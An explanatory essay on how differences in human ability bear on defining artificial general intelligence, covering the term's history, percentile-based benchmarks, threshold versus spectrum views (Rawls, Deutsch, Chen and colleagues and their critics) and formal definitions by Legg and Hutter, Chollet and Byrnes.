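# Intelligence as a spectrum or a threshold: what differences between people mean for defining artificial general intelligence

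## What "general" and "human-level" mean, and why it matters which humans are meant

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can handle a wide range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers disagree about how wide the range has to be and how well the system has to perform across it. Many say it should perform about as well as a person. But people differ greatly in ability, so this definition is incomplete unless it specifies which people the system is compared with and what share of them it has to outperform.

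Whether a system counts as generally intelligent or "human-level" can depend on which humans it is compared with. An imaginary office system, for example, drafts letters, fills in tax returns, translates contracts, repairs spreadsheets and plans business trips. It does most of these tasks better than most adults would, so "human-level" seems to understate its ability. But it never beats specialists in their own fields. Tax accountants prepare better returns, and professional translators translate contracts better. A single accountant given all the tasks would beat the system on tax returns but probably lose on translation and much of the rest, so the system would do better than her overall.

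Choosing which humans to compare machines with is partly a value judgment. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how people talk about AGI, treats intelligence as a "thick" concept, the philosophers' term for one that both describes and evaluates, as "brave" does. Calling behaviour intelligent is partly calling it desirable. Anyone who asks whether machines match human intelligence must therefore first say what counts as human intelligence, and test scores alone cannot settle that.

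### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a draft paper for a talk about future arms races. Mark Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, feared that fully automated military production would destabilise relations between rival powers. By AGI he meant systems that at least equal the human brain in complexity and speed, that can reason with general knowledge, and that can do almost any job in industry or the armed forces "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". They did not have to be conscious or modelled on the brain, as long as they could replace people in work such as running a mine, piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle. This standard is more demanding than it may look, because pilots, for example, train for years, and a machine that only matched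 untrained adults could not replace them.

The name came up again, independently, a few years later. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities, at the human level and beyond, under the provisional title *Real AI*. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives the year as 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's work.

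The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing, but Goertzel and Pennachin saw two problems with the term. It implied that other AI was weak, which seemed insulting to the builders of Deep Blue, a program that played very strong chess. It also already had a meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for a thesis about whether machines that behave as if they had minds really have them.

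The definition in the resulting book, which Burnell and colleagues quote, requires systems to have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, to be able to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and to learn to solve problems "that they didn't know about at the time of their creation". It does not mention humans. Yet *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) classifies Legg's and Goertzel's use of the term as human-level performance on cognitive tasks. In 2023 Legg himself set the standard at the "typical human", which Marcus rejected as too low in *no virginia agi is not imminent*.

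The term "AGI" caught on among researchers who thought their field had shrunk to single tasks such as chess, according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024). Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, heard the term as "a pejorative" because it implied that everyone outside the AGI camp was working on trivia. Mitchell also says that the common definitions dropped physical work once it became clear that robots would keep struggling with laundry and doorknobs. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then of the tasks a person can do at a computer with an internet connection, which is why the imaginary system above does desk work.

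### Narrow AI, human-level AI and superintelligence

A narrow AI system does only one kind of task, though it may do that task extremely well. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), Musser treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow. The first large language models, which learned to predict the next word from huge quantities of text, were general even though they could barely put a sentence together. Goertzel had earlier distinguished the generality of an intelligence from its degree in a formal definition. He also warned that "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general", because every system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

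Human-level AI is AI that matches human performance. The term specifies how well a system performs but not how many tasks it can do, so a program that plays chess as well as an average club player is human-level at chess and nothing else. It also doesn't specify which humans to use for comparison. Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", meaning that there is no reason to expect machines to stop there.

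Superintelligence clearly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. The idea is older than the term AGI. In a 1964 paper, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in jefftk, 2026, *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*). Good's definition is clearer than "human-level" about which humans are meant, because it requires the machine to beat the cleverest person at each activity by a wide margin.

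Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence. One way to conflate the two is to require that an AGI be able to do anything a human can do. *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Einstein was a human, so this requirement includes the abilities of every genius at once, which no living person has. A commenter under the post argued the opposite, that a definition which includes most humans is the bad one, since most people cannot do the things that make humanity interesting.

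### Percentile, median and standard deviation

A machine's percentile is the share of a comparison group that it outperforms, so it depends on who is in the group. Suppose five adults take a 20-question tax test and score 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13. A machine that scores 12 beats four of the five, which puts it at the 80th percentile. If the group is instead five tax accountants who score 14, 16, 17, 18 and 20, the same score beats none of them and puts the machine at the 0th percentile.

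The median is the score of the person in the middle when everyone is ranked by score. It is 10 for the adults and 17 for the accountants. In each group the mean, or ordinary average, equals the median, but the two can differ. If the best adult had scored 20 instead of 13, the mean would have risen from 10 to 11.4, while the median would have stayed at 10. One exceptional person can raise the mean, which is a reason to read "the typical human" as the median one.

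The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The five adults lie 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3 points from their mean, so the squared distances add up to 20 and average 4, and the standard deviation is 2. The machine is therefore one standard deviation above the average adult. The accountants' scores also have a standard deviation of 2, so the machine is two and a half standard deviations below the average accountant. Percentiles don't show these distances. Among the accountants, machines with 13 points and 3 points would both be at percentile zero, although the first nearly matches the weakest accountant and the second would be hopeless at the job.

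Burnell and colleagues propose measuring progress toward AGI with percentiles. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and want people and machines to take the same tests under the same conditions. A system above the human median on all ten would match at least half of the human sample in each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile would match almost everyone. They propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States), because real-world work draws on knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood and through schooling. This excludes adults who left school earlier, which probably raises the median somewhat.

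### The g factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the statistical factor that captures this tendency the g factor, where g stands for "general". Suppose 100 people take a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test. If the two skills were unrelated, about 25 of the 50 people in the upper half on vocabulary would also be in the upper half on arithmetic. If the scores had a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, about 33 would. Similar overlaps appear across a whole set of mental tests, and g is the single score per person that accounts for as much of the overlap as one score can.

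Researchers disagree about what g corresponds to in the mind. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that IQ tests, which psychologists use to estimate g, are snapshots of current cultural values and conditions. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines. She notes that some abilities work against each other, as in young children, who learn fast and flexibly but plan badly.

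Whatever the outcome of that debate, g is a poor guide to the "general" in AGI, because g describes differences among people and "general" describes the breadth of one system. Goertzel nevertheless counted the new name's echo of the g factor among its strengths. If everyone in a population scored exactly 10 on every test, there would be no correlations and so no g, yet each person could still cook, argue, do sums and learn a language. If five chess programs of unequal strength took separate tests on openings, endgames and timed puzzles, the stronger programs would probably do better on all three, and a common factor would appear in the scores, though none of the five could write a letter.

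### Two arguments about the bar, and what depends on them

There is an economic argument that a definition of AGI need not require the performance of the best humans. A machine that could do the work of below-average workers might reshape the economy, because such workers do a large amount of paid work and a company can copy the machine as often as it likes.

One objection to this reasoning is that it would imply that some people are not intelligent. If a machine lacks general intelligence because it falls short of some human standard, then a person who falls short of the same standard must lack it too.

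The answer matters outside philosophy, first for judging claims that AGI is already here. Musser observes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but that by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that when the chief executive of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither gave a definition or a test.

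Forecasts have the same weakness. Two forecasters may both expect machines to overtake the median adult at desk work in a certain year and specialists five years later. If one uses "AGI" for the first event and the other uses it for the second, their published dates will be five years apart even though they expect the same things to happen. Some forecasts avoid this problem by naming an event. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs ever better AI, to start in 2027, according to jefftk. That forecast depends on how machines compare with AI researchers and hardly at all on how they compare with the median adult.

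Money has also depended on what counts as AGI. According to Briefly's *The Man Who Invented AGI*, a deal between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on what would happen if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the two companies rewrote their terms in April 2026. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". A contract that used this definition would leave the parties to argue over whether "humans" means adults in general or the people who do the work for a living.

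Lawmakers face a similar problem. Government strategies already refer to AGI, and Mitchell told Scientific American that differing definitions could change how officials apply them. The computer scientist Pei Wang thinks it "simply impossible" to write one regulation that fits every definition. In January 2026, two members of the US Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, met security and industry experts to discuss how policymakers should understand advanced AI and which warning signs might mark a shift to more general systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026). If Congress attached legal duties to AGI, the developer of the imaginary office system would already have to comply if the standard were the median adult, but not yet if it were specialists in their own fields.

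## Degrees and cut-offs: how intelligence could be a spectrum, a threshold or both

A law that attached duties to AGI would need a cut-off, but that would not show that intelligence itself has one. People use "threshold" to mean three things: a line set by a definition, a real jump in what a system can do, and a line someone draws to make a decision.

Temperature changes continuously, but it can have all three kinds of cut-off. Germany's weather service counts a day as hot if the air reaches 30 degrees Celsius. This is only a definition, because nothing special happens to the air at that point. Freezing is a real jump, because water stays much the same as it cools from 3 degrees to 1 but turns to ice if it cools a little further. A town council that sends out gritting lorries whenever it expects the roads to fall below 1 degree is using a cut-off to make a decision. It chose 1 rather than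 0 because forecasts can be wrong, and it might choose a lower number if salt cost more.

The debate about AI includes all three kinds of threshold. OpenAI drew a line by definition in its charter. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who had a jump in mind when he wrote in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, that "a threshold was reached". A contract clause that takes effect when AGI arrives needs a line for a decision, even if ability doesn't jump at that point.

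Steady improvement can also look like a jump. Suppose a letter of twenty sentences is usable only if every sentence is right, and that errors in different sentences are independent. A system that gets 80% of its sentences right will produce a usable letter about 1% of the time. At 95% accuracy, about 36% of its letters are usable, and at 99%, about 82% are. Someone who saw only the letters would report a threshold, and there is one for writing letters, even though the underlying skill rose smoothly.

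### Clear cases and blurred boundaries

Suppose 1,001 systems are numbered from 0, a pocket calculator, to 1,000, a gifted adult, and each can do very slightly more than the one before. The calculator is not generally intelligent, and it seems that one tiny improvement could never give general intelligence to a system that lacks it. But then number 1 lacks it, so number 2 lacks it, and after a thousand such steps the gifted adult lacks it too. The same argument run backwards from the adult implies that the calculator is generally intelligent. Philosophers call a word vague if it allows such a series. They call the argument a sorites, after the Greek word for a heap, because similar steps seem to show that no number of grains makes a heap.

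Some philosophers reply that there is an exact line but nobody can know where it is. Others hold that many lines are acceptable, and that a system clearly qualifies only if it lies above all of them. Still others allow statements to be partly true. If system 0 is generally intelligent to degree 0, system 500 to degree 0.5 and system 1,000 to degree 1, then each step of the argument is wrong by only a thousandth, but over a thousand steps the errors add up to 1. On all three accounts, the calculator and the gifted adult remain clear cases, even if the systems between them are not.

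Intelligence can come in degrees without forming one line from low to high. The row of systems simplifies this by assuming that two systems can change places only if one becomes better overall. *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) points out that "more intelligent than" can make sense without a numerical scale, and that the ordering may be partial, so that some pairs of systems can't be ranked. The imaginary office system and a specialist translator could be such a pair. The 2026 paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many environments, which no single number can capture without arbitrary choices.

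The meaning of "intelligent", like that of "tall", also depends on the comparison group. A woman of 1.80 metres is tall among women but short among professional basketball players. A bright eight-year-old may solve fewer problems than an adult whom nobody calls bright. The blog Theories of Intelligence observes that in everyday life people often reserve the word for clever people and their feats, such as proving difficult theorems. Most people are not especially intelligent in that sense, but they still have intelligence, just as people who are not especially tall still have height.

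### Rawls's range property

A property can be all-or-nothing even though it rests on something that varies. The political philosopher John Rawls called one kind a range property in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and his example was being inside a circle. A point near the edge is as fully inside the circle as the centre is. For a circle of radius 1 around the origin, the point (0.9, 0.3) is inside because 0.9² + 0.3² = 0.9, which is less than 1, while (0.9, 0.5) is outside because 0.9² + 0.5² = 1.06.

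Rawls used the idea to explain how people with unequal capacities can have an equal claim to justice. Andersson explains in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality* that the relevant property is having certain moral capacities to at least a minimum degree, above all the capacity to understand principles of justice and act on them. General intelligence could have the same structure. Everyone above some minimum would have it equally, while differing in how much they know and how fast they learn. This might help answer the charge that human standards of intelligence demean people.

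Rawls wrote only that "the overwhelming majority of mankind" would meet his minimum. Kirby (2024), in *The Problem of Basic Equality*, objects that any proposed range could start a step higher or lower, and that the choice is arbitrary without some further fact. He contrasts range properties, such as being over ten metres long, with what he calls bare properties, such as having a length at all, which need no minimum.

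A cut-off might be justified because a new ability appears at the minimum. The philosopher Thomas Christiano, for instance, thinks that humans can reflect on the norms behind their conduct and beliefs, and that other higher mammals apparently cannot. Kirby answers that this ability also comes in degrees, which again raises the question of why having more of it should not count for more. Andersson instead defends Rawls by appealing to a purpose. Rawls's theory concerns fair terms of cooperation, so the minimum is whatever a person needs to cooperate. A cut-off for AGI could likewise be justified by a jump in ability or by a purpose that determines how much ability is enough.

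### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch believes intelligence jumps at a threshold and that nearly all people are above it. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he calls people universal explainers, meaning that a person could in principle come to understand anything anyone can explain. A review of the book on the website Fourmilab describes the emergence of the human brain as a phase transition, the physicists' term for changes such as freezing.

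An alphabet illustrates how gradual additions can produce a jump of this sort. In a script with one sign per word, each new sign lets people write one more word. With a letter for every sound in the language, they can write all its words, including those nobody has coined yet. The alphabet's inventors may have added the letters one at a time, but once every sound had a letter, adding more did not let people write any more words.

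Deutsch's argument, which he explains in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, has one part about hardware and one about software. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that the brain is such a computer, so its hardware is limited only in speed and memory, and people can extend both. A passage from his book, quoted in the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, cites Einstein's remark that he was cleverer with his pencil than without it. In *Deutsch Files II*, Deutsch told Naval that aliens might have faster computers with more memory, but those computers could not run a larger range of programs.

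Deutsch argues that even if love or mathematical insight depended on a special part of the brain, a person born without that part could acquire the ability. The part would communicate with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device could compute the same signals and do the same job.

The software part concerns how people reach explanations. They notice a problem, guess at answers and criticise the guesses, and Deutsch sees no subject closed to this method. He thinks that anyone who calls a subject incomprehensible should explain why, since the same could be suggested of any subject. In his view, people therefore share one repertoire and differ in what they know, how fast they think and what they care to learn.

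Deutsch places animals outside this repertoire. When Patel described a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle, Deutsch attributed this to a very sophisticated inherited program. He said that a dog stuck in a bush has no concept of briefly making things worse to get free. He treats today's machines similarly. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI*, a summary of a talk by Deutsch, reports his view that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and that AGIs, if anyone builds them, are people.

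Computational universality cannot support all this by itself. A home computer from the 1980s is also universal, given enough memory, but it does not create explanations. Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could install one. The jump must therefore lie in the program, but Deutsch writes in his essay *Creative blocks* that nobody can specify the distinctive ability of human brains the way programmers specify other functions. That makes it hard to check whether the ability is all-or-nothing, or who has it.

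Time is a severe limit too. A travelling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 30 cities has about 4.4 × 10³⁰ routes to choose from. A computer that checked a billion routes a second would need some 10,000 times the age of the universe to try them all. Cleverer methods solve this case quickly, but Deutsch accepts that there are many such problems that people could never solve in the time available. Time also limits learning. If one student needs ten years to master a subject and another would need a hundred, the subject is in both students' repertoires, but only the first will live long enough to practise it.

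Memory is a harder problem. An objection in the discussion of *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* is that finite memory limits which theories a person can entertain at all, so a quantitative limit becomes a qualitative one. Pencil and paper don't fully remove this limit. A reader who can keep only two lines in mind might check every step of a 500-line proof in a notebook and never see why the theorem is true. Deutsch could answer that better notation or an implant would help, and perhaps it would, but then his claim would be about people with equipment that nobody has yet.

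As a counterexample, Patel pointed to a national survey in which 21 to 24% of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy. People at that level cannot, for example, total a bank deposit slip. He asked Deutsch whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, apart from people with brain damage or similar defects. He compared the rest to a colleague who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, and to his own relatives, who had never wanted to learn other languages but did so quickly when they had to emigrate. In his view, someone from a culture without physics or formal logic would have to learn much more than a language, but could do so.

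The literacy figures alone do not refute Deutsch, since poor schooling or a different first language can also produce a low score. Patel's better evidence was that identical twins raised in different families have similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might unknowingly respond to some trait the twins share. That is possible, but he named no such trait, and until someone finds one, the more ordinary explanation, that genes affect how well brains work, is better. The twin evidence bears on why people differ, but it does not refute the idea that they share the same repertoire, because brains could differ from birth in speed and memory and still be universal.

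Deutsch's view does not provide a bar that an employer or a regulator could use. They need to know what a person or a machine will do this year, and they can learn little about that from a repertoire that might take centuries to exercise. Deutsch doubts that anyone can test for AGI the way engineers test software. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he would be convinced by a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it reached the answer. This can be a sufficient test but not a requirement, because it would exclude every human being so far.

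### The case for degrees

The spectrum view starts from performance instead. The AI researcher François Chollet has called general intelligence a spectrum. In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist defended the view more fully in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), which answers its title question with yes.

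They define general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth means competence across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within them. They don't specify exactly how much is sufficient. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that there is no "bright line" test and that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". They rely on paradigm cases, which are examples that nobody would seriously dispute. For example, humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. A child and Einstein both have it, but to very different degrees.

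Johnson, who reported on the comment for the University of California, writes that general intelligence on this approach does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking or abilities beyond those of humans. No individual person meets all these common demands, and Chen and colleagues think it unfair to make them of machines alone. They also exclude speed and profitability, which matter to companies, because they regard both as possible results of intelligence rather than part of it.

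They then sort the evidence into three tiers, each more demanding than the last. The lowest is the Turing-test tier, which includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test, a machine tries to pass as human in a written conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few humans make. The authors judged in February 2026 that the leading language models had reached the first two tiers. In an experiment at the same university in March 2025, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too," Chen told Johnson.

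Machines could have general intelligence even if it has no sharp cut-off. A man of 2.10 metres is tall wherever the boundary of "tall" lies, and likewise a system that clearly exceeds a clear case of general intelligence has it too. The tiers also have to be evidence rather than requirements, since a four-year-old who cannot read has general intelligence but would fail the basic literacy in the lowest tier. The weak point is the step from "exceeds people on these tasks" to "exceeds a clear case". Models do far better than most people at some things and worse at others. If abilities do not fall on a single scale, a model can outdo a child at olympiad mathematics without outdoing the child in general intelligence.

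### What the critics dispute

Many philosophers objected within days, mostly to the verdict on machines. Kenny Easwaran raised a more basic objection in the comments at Daily Nous, questioning whether there is anything general here that comes in degrees. Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does. They appeal to Alan Turing, but Easwaran doubts that Turing would have shared their assumption. Turing had a precise notion of universality for computation, and it is not clear that he would have applied it to intelligence.

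Easwaran reads Turing as treating intelligence as behaviour that suits a range of circumstances, and behaviour that comes too late is not suitable. A universal machine that imitates a faster one may do everything the faster one does but be much less intelligent because it is much slower. This counts against Deutsch, who treats speed as a removable limit, and against the comment's decision to leave speed out. The argument favours a spectrum on which speed matters.

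The blog post *Turing cycles* describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so machines may have it in one sense but not in another. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly rejects the idea that intelligence is a potent substance of which Einstein had more than the average person. He prefers to think of it as a set of algorithms, each good at some things and bad at others. Neither view implies a sharp cut-off, but both make it harder to treat intelligence as a single spectrum.

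Chen and colleagues begin with a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. When critics object that some of those tasks involve moving a body, Chen and colleagues call this an anthropocentric bias and point out that people would ascribe intelligence to a disembodied alien on the radio. Daniel Story replies at Daily Nous that their own definition was anthropocentric, so the alien might be intelligent and still lack general intelligence as they had defined it. Story does not challenge their claim that intelligence comes in degrees, but his reply shows that they do not keep the list of tasks fixed, and changing that list can move a system up or down the scale.

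Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argues against using behaviour as the criterion for intelligence. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible message, could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Such a table is physically impossible, because there are about 10²⁹⁵ possible messages of 200 characters from a set of 30 symbols and only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant, because the example shows that good output and intelligence are different things.

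Maudlin adds that how a behaviour came about affects how strongly it indicates intelligence. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but not after learning that many people are making imitation fruit. In the same way, he thinks an answer that is good evidence of intelligence in an unaided human is weaker evidence in a machine that engineers built to produce such answers. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, similarly argues that statistical prediction of the next piece of text, the known mechanism of language models, explains their behaviour without any appeal to understanding. Both could be right about machines even if intelligence comes in degrees among people and animals. But if Maudlin is right, task scores are only evidence of a position on that scale and cannot define it.

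Edward Feser's reply, *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), is also mainly about machines. He calls the definition circular, since "cognitive" tasks are presumably those that require intelligence. He also finds it too broad to separate intelligence from imitation, just as "yellowish metal" is too broad to separate gold from pyrite. He argues that computers respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so better performance only yields a better simulation, much as a stage magician who improves his tricks gets no closer to real magic.

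But Feser's own account of intelligence is a threshold view, though it sets no minimum score. He distinguishes the essence of a thing from features that follow from it. Water is clear because of its chemical composition, but its clearness is not what makes it water. In his view, skill at mathematics or science follows from intelligence in the same way, and immaturity or brain damage can block that skill. The essence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one to another. A person who never learns algebra can have that capacity as fully as a mathematician. A commenter on his blog pointed out that circumstances can also prevent people from forming abstract concepts or reasoning logically, so it is unclear why these abilities belong to the essence and the ability to do mathematics does not.

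## What makes an intelligence general: breadth, learning and evenness

Nobody has a way to score the capacity for abstract thought that Feser regards as the essence of intelligence. AI researchers have mostly defined general intelligence by what they could in principle observe: how much a system achieves, how efficiently it learns, what it can figure out, or how evenly it succeeds. The definitions differ in whether they set a cut-off and in how clearly they include people of below-average ability.

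### Legg and Hutter: success across all environments

Shane Legg, who proposed the name AGI to Goertzel, later worked out a mathematical definition of intelligence with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent can be a program, an animal or a person pressing keys, and the environment is whatever it interacts with. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward from the environment, then takes an action. The reward is a number that shows how well things are going.

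In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and it wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of its results in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

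Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and Υ is the agent's score. The sum runs over all environments whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a typical random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

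Legg and Hutter cannot weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many. They give simpler ones more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

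Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earns the full reward in the most complex one and nothing elsewhere scores 0.125. A generalist that earns 0.4 in each scores 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. This is why Legg and Hutter rank a very simple learner, one that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, above the chess computer Deep Blue. But an agent that earns 0.7 in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two also scores 0.35. The total combines breadth and depth, so nobody can tell from the score alone which produced it.

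This definition measures intelligence by degree and sets no cut-off. An agent that acts at random is near the bottom, and AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, is at the top. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank. Much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, and they thought it possible that some learning algorithms would compare well with a person. A below-average person would presumably still score far above Deep Blue, because she can pick up simple regularities in almost any environment. It is harder to say how far she would be from the average person. An environment that takes 20 more bits to describe counts only about a millionth as much, so differences that appear only in complex environments would hardly affect the score. But some tasks that are simple to describe are still hard, such as playing the board game Go, which has short rules.

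Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for everything. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore look for versions that a computer could calculate. A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a one-symbol command for chess, chess would have a very large weight. Legg and Hutter reply that switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable languages. But even 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of a million. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, points out that a suitable choice of language can make any software agent score as optimal.

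### Chollet: how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines a system's intelligence by its learning rather than its results, as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" (quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*). The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start (priors), how much practice it had (experience) and how far new situations differ from the practised ones (generalisation difficulty).

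Suppose two players become equally good at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20,000. If they began with the same knowledge, the first learned far more efficiently, although a match between them would be about even. If the first had played a similar game for years, part of her advantage would come from what she already knew, and Chollet's measure would discount that part.

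He also distinguishes levels of generalisation, which *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes at length. At the local level, or robustness, a system copes with expected kinds of variation within one task, as a spam filter does with new emails. At the broad level, or flexibility, it copes with surprises across a family of related tasks. A robot that could pass Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test of making coffee in any stranger's kitchen would be at about this level. Extreme generalisation, which is what Chollet means by generality, covers all tasks within human experience. He adds that it is general only "in a limited sense", because a further level, universality, would cover any task that could practically be tackled in our universe.

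Chollet measures efficiency on a continuous scale and divides the range of tasks into levels. A man who takes three times as long as his colleagues to learn a new spreadsheet program is less efficient, but he can still learn to cook, drive, play cards and settle a quarrel, so his range is a human one. A cut-off appears only when someone asks how efficient an AGI must be. According to Bennett, Chollet requires an AGI to acquire skills at least as well as a human, which again raises the question of which human. Bennett's own standard is an artificial scientist, a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. That is more specific, but many people might not meet it.

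Efficient learning on a test may also be a poor guide to usefulness elsewhere. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compared language models on ARC, Chollet's set of abstract puzzles, and on a site where users choose the better of two answers. Models that did better on the puzzles did not reliably do better with users. This is a reason not to treat one puzzle score as a measure of general ability, though it doesn't refute Chollet's definition, since people may prefer an answer for its style.

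### Byrnes: figuring out what one cannot yet do

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future brain-like AI, is more interested in what a system can figure out how to do than in what it can do when it is switched on. In *Response to Blake Richards*, he imagines asking an AI as general as a very competent human to predict how proteins fold. If the AI doesn't know how, it downloads AlphaFold, the program that does this, or, if AlphaFold doesn't exist, reads the textbooks and tries to invent such a program.

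Byrnes was answering Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher, who doubted that one system could fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about a grandmother's visit. Richards argued that every learning method has to favor some kinds of problem at the expense of others. In reply, Byrnes replaced each task with that of *building a system* to do it. The finished systems may have nothing in common, but the work of understanding a problem, finding out what is known and designing a solution is similar each time. He imagined giving the young mathematician John von Neumann the scientific literature, a laboratory, money to hire people and 30 years for each project. Von Neumann might not succeed every time, but it would not be absurd to expect him to.

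Byrnes sees no sharp line between such systems and ordinary AI. The LessWrong post *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues instead that general intelligence is binary and that a system with it works in a qualitatively different way. A commenter on Byrnes's FAQ, *Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the difference is mostly quantitative, and that longer memory, better reasoning and a robot body would gradually turn a chatbot into something like a new intelligent species.

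Figuring things out does not require genius, although Byrnes's examples are von Neumann and an AI that founds companies as skilfully as the best human chief executive. A woman who has never repaired a tap might watch a video, buy the wrong washer, ask a neighbour and then get it right. She would have done on a small scale what von Neumann would do with proteins. Byrnes includes the use of tools and helpers in the ability, so asking the neighbour counts as part of figuring it out. On this account a below-average person has general intelligence, though she can figure out fewer things and needs more time.

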